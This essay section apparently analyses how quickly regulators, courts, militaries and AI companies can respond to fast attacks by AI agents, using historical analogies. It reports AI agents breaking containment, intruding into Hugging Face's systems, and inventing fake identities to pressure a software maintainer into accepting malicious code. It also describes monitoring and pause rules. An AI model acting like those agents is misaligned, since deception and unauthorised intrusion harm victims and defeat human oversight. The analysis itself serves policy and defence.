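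An agent that can replicate will not necessarily try to. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), replication attempts in tests have usually followed a specific trigger in the situation, and current systems may have no lasting drive to copy themselves. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. These findings are reassuring about agents acting on their own initiative, but much less so about people deliberately releasing replicating agents, which, according to the paper, even attackers with few resources may soon be able to do.

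### Can software outrun physical limits?

Physical bottlenecks in chip plants, power supply, robot factories or laboratories could slow an attack by an AI system. If its plan depended on building its own chip plant, its opponents would probably have years to respond. One of the larger disagreements about where AI is heading is over how firmly such limits hold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that software improvements could keep AI progress accelerating despite physical limits on hardware. They describe a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to make better AI systems, without needing more chips. For the loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. Based on past gains in software efficiency, they think there is a roughly even chance of this. If the loop doesn't keep accelerating, they still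 expect computing power for the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold before it reaches limits such as electricity supply.

In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, which they round up to 1,000. They multiply this by ten to allow for delays from experiments and equipment, so the requirement becomes 10,000-fold growth. In their conservative scenario, with no feedback loop and no further growth in training runs, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort. Over ten years that is about ten million-fold growth, or about 1,000 times the requirement.

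MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for thinking that a factor of ten is enough. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset slow drug trials. Because cognitive work would be so abundant, researchers could devote the equivalent of millions of years to designing the most informative experiments. Simulations could replace some experiments, and human workers could move into running the rest until robots took over. They concede that the shift to robots would start slowly, and compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of someone extremely drunk.

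The factor of ten is still a guess, and it may be the wrong kind of correction. If thinking is a poor substitute for physical work, scarce laboratories impose a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues implied a low ceiling of this kind in software, though science may differ. But MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking becomes less and less useful when equipment does not grow with it, so the disagreement is about how easily thinking can replace experiments and how fast the supply of equipment would respond.

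The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view, that real-world adoption and experiment set the pace. In its strongest form, the argument is that much useful knowledge comes only from trying something and observing the result. A model can propose a thousand treatments in an hour, but researchers would still have to follow patients for a year to learn which treatments harm them by then. Organisations also have to learn what a new tool is good for, and they are right to do so slowly where mistakes would be serious. The gap that Demirer and colleagues measured between code written and products released is what one would expect if this view were right.

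Both sides could be right about the economy as a whole and still mislead someone thinking about attacks. An attacker can't rely on averages, because a breakthrough in mathematics can't replace a missing machine that the plan requires. Slow adoption is also less reassuring for defenders than it seems, because an attack needs only one group to use the tool well once, whether or not hospitals and factories change their habits.

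### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on AI and physical work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the procedure for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work, and participants had to choose their own materials.

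Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main result. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a more than doubled success rate.

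AI did help people get further before they failed. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, the task of growing cells and keeping them alive, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Everyone could work on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat the six days as a rough sign of overall efficiency rather than a direct measure of speed at cell culture. Needing fewer attempts saves time when each attempt is slow. If a physical step lasts a week and works one time in four, it takes 28 days on average. Advice that raises the chance of success to one in two cuts this to 14 days, but no advice can bring it below seven.

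The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes. The participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, which limits what the result implies about trained people or teams.

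AISI rates AI's help more highly. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in cell culture. AISI's pattern does not prove that the model made the difference, because keen participants may both ask more questions and do better work. The randomised trial deserves more weight on how much AI adds, but only for models of its own generation. It also tested only people who used AI as an adviser, not an agent directing robots or experienced staff.

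### Using people and machines that already exist

An attacker may be able to skip the slow steps. The Mongols manned the siege of Baghdad largely with soldiers from peoples they had already conquered, and they did not train siege engineers from childhood. Similarly, an agent that needs computing power can rent or hijack machines that others spent years building, rather than wait for a chip plant. This can shrink a step from years to minutes, so today's stock of chips, robots and laboratories matters more to an attack than the time it would take to build new ones.

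Existing equipment saves less time on steps whose length is set by the process itself. Using an existing, fully staffed laboratory saves the time needed to build and equip one, but cells grown there still divide at the usual rate. Running several batches at once improves the odds that one succeeds, but doesn't make any batch ready sooner.

People can also carry out physical steps for an agent, or grant permissions it lacks, if it pays, deceives or persuades them. AISI found an attempt at this in one of its own hacking tests. According to AISI, agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs, and AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI's account of the most serious case. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the project's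 maintainer had to approve it. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to agree.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Its attack had reached a step that depended on how quickly a person responded, and it tried to hurry that person. A maintainer who takes two days to answer delays the attack by two days, and may also refuse, ask a colleague or report the strange messages.

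## How quickly courts, regulators and militaries can act

The maintainer whom AISI's agent pressed for approval could have refused on the spot. Courts and regulators can rarely act that quickly, because they have to establish what happened, let the other side answer and give reasons that others can check. These steps are deliberately slow, to protect people from officials who are mistaken or have a grudge.

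In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents got administrator access in under 13 hours, and the company shut them out about 46 hours after their first command. An institution would have had to act within that time to stop the attack rather than punish someone for it later.

### Regulators and the pacing problem

Regulators ordinarily take a long time to act. Officials must first learn of an event, usually from the company, a victim or the press. They request documents, wait for them, and work out what happened and which law it broke, if any. The company then answers the charges. If the officials still want to impose a penalty or an order, they give reasons, and the company can challenge the decision in court. The company's agents can keep operating as before until an order takes effect.

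By mid-October, most official responses to the summer's incidents were still requests for information. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The Ukrainian site inshe.tv, relaying an article from Zn.ua, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about security incidents. It adds that a US government group on superintelligence told AI companies on 9 October to report model failures immediately. On 14 October, the European Union's AI Office began its first checks under the EU's AI Act because agents had escaped their developers' control.

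| Official response | Date in 2026 | Days after the first command at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry opens | 5–11 September | 56 to 62 |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the US president | 29 September | 80 |
| FTC official confirms a probe | 30 September | 81 |
| US group demands immediate incident reports | 9 October | 90 |
| EU AI Office begins checks | 14 October | 95 |

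Even the quickest of these steps took about 30 times as long as Hugging Face's own countermeasure. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody outside OpenAI could have investigated the company's role before it disclosed it on 21 July, and none of these steps was meant to stop the July attack. The date given for the FTC is only when an official confirmed its probe to Reuters. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, it started in response to something else.

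Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the wider difficulty that a technology changes faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. If a dangerous ability of AI systems doubled every six months and a rule took two years to write, the ability would be 16 times as great by the time the rule took effect, and the rule might address the wrong danger.

The pacing problem is a delay in writing rules, which is different from the delay in responding to a single attack. An agency can still take months to enforce an up-to-date rule, and it can sometimes act within hours with no rule at all by using a power from an older law. But slow rule-writing also slows the response to an attack, because when no law fits, officials spend the early part of an emergency working out what they may do.

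Lawmakers had made little progress on regulating AI by autumn 2026. The European Union had postponed part of its AI Act to 2027 and 2028. In the United States, two members of the House introduced a bill in July on catastrophic AI risks, the FRONTIER Act. Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that as of October, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

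Some regulatory gaps come from what lawmakers choose to leave out, rather than from slowness. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) goes back to 1973, when a US advisory committee recommended a code for the fair use of personal data. Congress turned the principles into law the next year, but chose to apply them only to federal agencies and not to business. It went on to pass narrow privacy laws in response to individual scandals. When companies began to collect data on the internet in the 1990s, the FTC had to rely on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result regulatory debt, by analogy with the hasty patches that programmers later have to clean up.

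Some of the delay also comes from within the agencies. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, blames industry influence and rigid procedure, and says recent Supreme Court decisions have worsened the problem. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law, so an agency presumably needs a stronger case before it acts. Funding is also short. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

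### The export-control order of June 2026

One regulator acted at roughly the speed of an attack. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

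The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented because the controls applied to the mere use of a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the move as an escalation that could force AI companies to check users' nationality.

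The department saved time by skipping steps that slow an ordinary case. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company gathered that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. It said the technique led Fable 5 to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, so it may have understated the danger. But if it is right about the other models, the order took a tool away from Anthropic's customers while attackers could still use several equivalents.

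The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Officials had stopped the models in an evening, but they and the company took well over two weeks to settle whether that was the right decision. A hearing beforehand might have avoided this delay, but the models would have kept running while it took place.

Much of the criticism concerns accountability. Analysts at the Cato Institute complained that the administration had effectively forced major models to shut down without a public explanation. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the two sides ended the restrictions through informal negotiation. They add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release around the same time. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider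 it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency decisions.

This criticism is about fairness, but it also bears on speed. A company that knows the rule in advance can prepare to comply, while one that gets an unexplained letter has to guess. Officials who don't have to give reasons can also choose not to act. Kornbluh complains that the same Commerce Department sat on another case, Megaspeed, for a year. Its quick action in June therefore doesn't show that it will act quickly next time.

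An order of this type would also have done little to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It restricted who could use a model, but those agents were running in a test inside the company that made them.

### What a court needs before it can stop anyone

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A permanent injunction normally comes at the end of a case, which can take years. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction while the case continues, or a temporary restraining order in the days before both sides can be heard. US federal judges can issue a restraining order without notice to the other side only if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued this way lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

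A preliminary injunction takes more argument. The party seeking it has to show that it will probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that this harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the other side, and that the order would serve the public.

Judges can act quickly when asked. WLRN's *Appeals court denied Hope Florida publication ban, opens second leak probe* (2026) describes a dispute, unrelated to AI, over a grand jury report. On 16 October, Florida officials asked an appeals court to ban publication of the report, and the court refused the same day. At 11:36 that night, the Republican Party of Florida asked a county court to impose a similar ban without a hearing. The first judge stepped aside, and the replacement refused just after noon on 20 October, telling the party to serve the defendants and arrange a hearing. The refusal came about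 84 hours after the request, including a weekend.

American judges are especially reluctant to ban speech, so their refusals are a poor guide to how they would treat a runaway AI agent. How long the courts took is more informative. The appeals court acted quickly enough to have made a difference at Hugging Face, but 84 hours is nearly twice as long as the agents ran commands there.

A contested injunction takes weeks. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to Vanguard, in a dispute that predates the June order. A judge blocked a government-wide ban on the company on 26 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026) and the law firm Faegre Drinker. The company waited between 26 and 53 days, depending on the date of the February ban, even though it had a known opponent, expert lawyers and strong reasons to hurry.

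A court also needs someone to give the order to. Between 11 and 20 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so it couldn't have named anyone to a court. Judges can sometimes avoid this problem by ordering a hosting company to disconnect certain machines, whoever is using them. In July, such an order might have cut off the outside machine that the agents used as a base. But the models that chose the agents' commands ran on OpenAI's side, so the agents could have looked for another base.

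A court order works only if the person who receives it can comply. OpenAI could stop its agents, but someone who has released a self-copying program onto other people's devices cannot recall it, even under threat of prison for contempt.

### The lawsuits over AI agents

The first suit over the Hugging Face breach came 80 days after the agents' first command. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

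*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, reports that LASST's suit relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under this law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

LASST may still find it hard to win. The computer crime law it invokes covers someone who "knowingly" gains access to a system without permission, or causes such access. OpenAI's responders seem not to have known about the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended. A rule that removes the autonomy defence doesn't obviously establish that OpenAI knew, though LASST could point to the warnings of June and early July. LASST was also not the victim of the break-in. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued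 by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, it claims harm because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident.

LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development practices. Such an order could affect the next attack, but it would mostly repeat what the law already requires.

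Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and on 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) places the filing in Highlands County, where the party had to wait 84 hours in the grand jury dispute. The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in October, mentions the request but no ruling.

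On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says most of the allegations concern children and misleading claims about safety. Some of the states also want the courts to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they share human values. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI* quotes the Kansas attorney general saying the states would not "hold our breath" for Congress.

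These suits could considerably affect how companies develop AI, but they come far too late as responses to a fast attack. Most of them describe harm to young users that built up over months, which is the sort of harm that courts can address through ordinary procedure.

### Anthropic's proposal for a power to halt models

In June, Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governing the most capable models. Developers would publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators. An agency could act if, for example, an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could impose anything from fines to restrictions on models already in use.

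The framework lists several safeguards against misuse of this power, including a requirement that the agency sue rather than impose anything by itself. Anthropic includes an exception for imminent catastrophic risks, under which either the lawsuit is fast-tracked or the agency acts first and its order lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. These are options for lawmakers to combine, and Anthropic does not choose between them.

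The draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before a model could be suspended. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only the district court in Washington, DC, could order a suspension, and only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator who found such a threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

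If the evaluator takes the full 72 hours, the department spends one day on its petition, and the judge takes 84 hours, as in Highlands County, the halt comes after 180 hours, or seven and a half days. That would be too late for the intrusion at Hugging Face, but soon enough for the invented attack from earlier with a 30-day wait. If everyone hurried, the procedure might fit into two days, but a defender can't plan on that.

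Critics mostly object to how much the department would have to prove. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He is right about the wording, but a judge who has to decide whether a catastrophe is imminent can hardly ignore that harm.

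His other objection seems stronger. The draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Today, somebody worried about a model can try any of 50 state court systems as well as the federal courts. The draft would leave the matter to one department and one court, and if either was slow, nobody else could step in.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is milder. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes him as calling the bill pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He allows that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a limited shutdown power if they don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. After the events of February and June, Anthropic clearly had reason for such distrust, as well as an interest in the result.

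Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can for urgent workplace dangers. He said the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and promised to revise the language on state law. He also said the draft leaves export controls in place. That claim is hard to reconcile with the report in The News that the draft bars every other department or officer from suspending a model.

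Mowshowitz answered in a second post on thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that a dangerous model should be taken down first and argued over afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He thinks the government already did this with Fable 5, but in a terrible, ad hoc way, and that a formal power with a quick appeal would be better.

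The exception in Anthropic's June framework comes close to this and looks like the best version on offer. An agency that can act before a judge approves might need one day instead of seven and a half. If its order lapsed after, say, a week without that approval, customers would have lost access for seven days instead of 19 in a mistake like the one Anthropic alleges. The time limit would not stop the agency from abusing the threat of an order it never issues.

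None of these versions would have helped much in July, because a judge would have had to believe that the agents were about to do far worse than steal data from one company. But Cimino says the draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, and would require companies to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. Both changes fit the July case better than the June framework did.

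### Militaries and permission given in advance

Armed forces have dealt with fast attacks for much longer than regulators have. Their rules of engagement set out when, how and against whom they may use force. Some grant standing authority to use force, as in air defence against incoming missiles. Other decisions go up the chain of command, perhaps as far as the head of government. A request that spends an hour at each of five levels takes five hours to decide.

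Human approval is slow by design because force can't be undone and someone has to answer for it afterwards. An opinion article in the national security publication The Cipher Brief argues that in some cases this slowness can now lead to defeat. AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret almost to nothing, but if a person must still decide, the whole process is limited to human speed, and an opponent that lets machines decide can act faster.

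The article applies this mainly to defence against hacking. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028.

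Suppose a person needs an hour to review each repair that an AI system proposes. If attackers need a day to attack, the review uses about 4 per cent of the available time and is well worth doing. If they need an hour, it uses all of the time, and if they need a minute, it finishes 59 minutes late. The argument that human review is too slow is therefore still rather weak at the speeds of 2026, and becomes strong only if the projections of faster attacks hold. These times also measure how long it takes until the first attack on anyone, and most defenders will not be the first target.

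The article is more convincing on what the reviewer does. It cites press reports about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. Under pressure to strike quickly, low-ranking operators approved names they had no time to check. Such an approval adds delay without adding safety, and it puts the blame on someone who didn't really make the decision. The article concludes that commanders ought either to slow the system down until the review is genuine or to admit that the machine decides and hold the people who authorised it responsible.

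It also separates reversible from irreversible actions, which seems the right distinction. Hugging Face could have let a program cut off suspicious network access on 11 July. If the alarm had been false, some users would have lost a few hours. A missile strike on the suspected attacker can't be undone, and it requires correctly identifying the attacker, which took until 20 July.

That attribution would have led to a company in San Francisco. No sensible rule of engagement covers an accident at a domestic business, so the speed of the armed forces did not matter in the July incident. Military speed matters when the attacker is a foreign state, or when a government believes it is.

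### Two automated sides

White warns that two automated forces could push each other into a crisis before any leader knew of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side takes one minute to answer the other's last move and replies with 10 per cent more force, while leaders need 30 minutes to learn what is happening and agree to stop. By then there have been 30 replies, and the last is about 17 times as strong as the opening move. If a person had to approve each reply and took 30 minutes over it, there would have been only one.

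The outcome depends heavily on the rule the machines follow. If each response is 10 per cent weaker than the last, the exchange shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original strength in the same half-hour. Automatic responses therefore need not escalate, but each side has to choose a restrained rule before the crisis and trust that the other has done the same. An opponent who knows the rule can exploit it by striking hard once and counting on a weaker reply.

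The case for automating a defence is strongest when it only blocks, isolates or repairs, because the other side then has nothing to respond to and no chain of moves begins. The strongest objection applies to responses that reach into the attacker's own systems, which the attacker's machines may treat as a new attack. In a 2020 RAND wargame that Daniels cites, machines missed signals meant to calm things down. That is one reason to expect this, though the wargame tested much older ideas of what AI can do.

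In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. It could speed up attribution, because one government can tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, or ask about one before retaliating. But officials still have to call each other, and in the invented exchange the machines make a move every minute while the officials talk.

The channel between Beijing and Washington also works only if the side being asked knows the answer. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have used the channel to ask Washington what was happening. Washington could not have answered before 20 July, because OpenAI itself had not made the connection. The channel would probably be most useful in the days after an attack, when a wrong guess about who was responsible could provoke a second, worse attack.

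### Is the institution the right opponent?

The institutions compared with AI agents so far were never likely to catch them while they were still acting. The company that runs the agents can stop them much faster, because it needs nobody's permission to shut down its own software. In principle, an engineer can end a run in minutes. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the alert on the 19th, and AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it.

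Even the fastest government action of the year depended on a company. The Commerce Department sent a letter, and Anthropic switched off the models. When an institution acts against an AI system, the company running the system usually has to take the last step, so the total delay includes the company's response time as well as the institution's.

For a single fast attack, then, the company is the opponent that matters. AI agents will act faster than the courts, but that doesn't show much, because courts deal with an attack after it has happened.

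A company that can stop a run may not want to. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that their agents were scanning the network, and let the test continue. Suppose that stopping a test costs $1 million, and that one alert in a hundred leads to a break-in. A company that considers only its own money will stop the test if it expects a break-in to cost it more than $100 million. If the victims would bear most of the damage, it will let the test run. Courts and regulators can change this calculation by making the company pay for the damage. They can act slowly, because the prospect of having to pay influences the company's decision before an attack happens.

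Institutions also have more time to act than the 46 hours. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, 46 days before they ran a command at Hugging Face. A judge who took 84 hours or an official who took an afternoon could have intervened in that time, but neither knew there was anything to stop. Anthropic's June framework would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident. If that period had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already downloading private data.

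Competition, however, discourages AI companies from pausing. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A company in that position might welcome a rule that made its rivals pause too, and only a government can impose one.

Sometimes there is no cooperative company. If a criminal group runs a downloaded model on rented machines, a court order has to go to the cloud company instead. If the group has hijacked machines in several countries, there may be nobody to serve with an order, and each victim has to block the agents on its own.

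## How institutions adapt after a first attack

An institution that is too slow to stop one attack can still change before the next. Hungary had 43 years between the Mongol withdrawal in 1242 and the next full invasion, and it used much of that time to build walls.

### Hungary's castles and the invasion of 1285

Béla IV gave nobles incentives to build castles on easily defended sites. Laszlovszky and colleagues cite the historian Erik Fügedi, who counted between 147 and 172 new castles from 1242 to 1300, and 22 towns with new privileges in the first three decades. By 1246 Béla had also settled large numbers of Cumans in the kingdom, which gave him steppe cavalry again. Ordinary people had to provide taxes and labour for the castles and sometimes complained, while the nobles who owned them gained power, which weakened the king.

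Most of the castles stood near the western and northern borders, facing Austria and Bohemia, rather than on the plain that the Mongols had ravaged. Laszlovszky and colleagues explain that the west had kept its people and income, so it could afford to build. Béla was also fighting Austria and Bohemia. The number of castles therefore overstates how much of the building was a response to the Mongols.

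Tibor Szőcs describes the Mongols' later attacks in a chapter of Nagy (2023), *The Mongols in Central Europe*. They raided the Transylvanian border at least twice in the early 1260s without reaching the interior. Around the turn of 1285, a larger army invaded and got as far as Pest. It was led by Nogai and Töle Buqa, two princes of the Golden Horde, the western part of the by then divided empire. The Danube had not frozen that winter, so they could not ride across it as Batu's men had. The ferrymen near Pest grew rich, probably by taking refugees to the safer bank. The Mongols left in about March or April.

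No royal army went out to meet the Mongols. Historians don't know where King Ladislaus IV, Béla's grandson, was during the invasion, and his queen shut herself in Buda castle with her barons. Szőcs thinks the news came late and the Hungarians judged it safer to hold castles than to risk a battle. Every clash recorded in the charters that rewarded the defenders took place near a castle or a walled town. Local men came out from behind their walls, attacked scattered groups of Mongols and freed some of their captives.

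Hungary still could not muster an army any faster, but the castles made a muster less necessary. The people in each one could defend themselves without waiting for the king, and an attacker had to stop and besiege a castle to take it. The response lag fell to roughly the time it takes to shut a gate, but only for people inside. A provost who wrote during the invasion reported that few nobles and soldiers had died, but that more than 7,000 peasants and weak or sick people had. His numbers are unreliable, since he also counted 200,000 attackers, but the contrast is believable.

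Laszlovszky and colleagues take the stronger resistance of 1285 as a sign that Hungary had learned from the first invasion. Szőcs also considers the castle strategy a success, "at least in the case of an invasion of this size". That qualification matters because the Mongols didn't try to take major castles this time. They seem to have come for loot and captives, and they went home with plenty of both. Bad weather in the mountains did them more harm than the Hungarians did, and many of Töle Buqa's men starved after losing their way. The castles probably saved many lives in 1285, but they didn't have to hold out against an army that meant to stay.

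The Cuman half of the policy worked less well. Ladislaus defeated a Cuman revolt in 1282, and some of the defeated Cumans fled to the Mongols. According to the Hungarian chronicles, they urged the invasion of 1285. If so, some of the people Béla had settled to defend the country, or their children, helped bring about the next attack.

### A state that had no second chance

The Khwarazmian Empire, in Central Asia and Iran, collapsed before it could reform. Genghis Khan invaded in 1219. The ruler, Muhammad II, had a large army but spread it among his fortified cities instead of fighting in the open. Bukhara fell in February 1220 and Samarkand in March. Muhammad fled to an island in the Caspian Sea and died there within the year. His son Jalal al-Din beat a Mongol force at Parwan in 1221, but by then little of the state was left to rebuild, and Genghis Khan defeated him on the Indus a few months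 later.

Muhammad's plan looks rather like Hungary's in 1285, but it failed. Genghis Khan had come to conquer and had brought siege engineers, so the walls only delayed him, and no relieving army used the delay. Building castles was a good lesson for the attack Hungary faced, but it could easily have been the wrong one for a different attack.

Béla had also fled to an island, but he had a kingdom to return to. The worst destruction was on the plain. The Mongols spent only a few months west of the Danube, where enough of Hungary's forces survived for Béla to attack Austria almost at once. He and his successors were then lucky to get more time, because from the 1260s the Golden Horde was often busy fighting the Mongols of Iran, for reasons unrelated to Hungarian reform.

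Hugging Face also survived its first attack. It lost data in July 2026 but kept its systems, its staff and enough evidence to work out what had gone wrong. An institution can learn from an attack like that. An attack that destroyed the institution or did irreparable harm would leave it in Muhammad's position, however well it might have learned.

### Brakes that people set in advance

The castles spared local people the wait for a king. Stock exchanges go further and let machines stop trading without waiting for anyone.

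On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

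At 2:32 pm an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it to sell the equivalent of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster, although few people wanted to hold the contracts. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

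A committee could not have met in five seconds, but the exchange had in effect given its computers standing authority to halt trading. People had taken the time beforehand to decide what counted as an emergency, so the computers only had to detect one.

Individual shares had no such brake. Some traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The United States had had market-wide halts since 1988, but by 2010 they required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and the Dow fell slightly less than that. The people who set that threshold had the crash of October 1987 in mind and did not plan for one that would be over in half an hour.

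Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In April 2013 exchanges began replacing these pauses with a moving price band for each share, and the threshold for halting the whole market dropped to a 7 per cent fall. The market hit that threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and reopened each time.

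Badly chosen thresholds for halting trading can worsen a sell-off. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading temporarily when the market fell 5 per cent and closing it for the day at 7 per cent. The thresholds were so close together that after the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before the second. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

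Markets suit this kind of brake unusually well. A price is a single number that everyone can see, and the exchange controls where trading happens and can cancel bad trades afterwards. No comparable number shows whether an AI agent is misbehaving. An agent that scans a network may be attacking it or running a test it was assigned. An agent looking for a way out may also search for gaps in the rules, which a falling market doesn't do.

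### What changed after July 2026

One of OpenAI's new rules resembles a trading halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes programs that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

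Under the new rule, OpenAI's staff would have needed proof that the run was safe to continue after the scanning alert on 27 June, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it. If everything went to plan, the company would act about an hour after its monitors picked something up, compared with the roughly 13 hours the July agents took to get administrator access. But people still make the decision, and staff who knew that the scanning came from a hacking test might have called the alert false within the half-hour and let the test continue.

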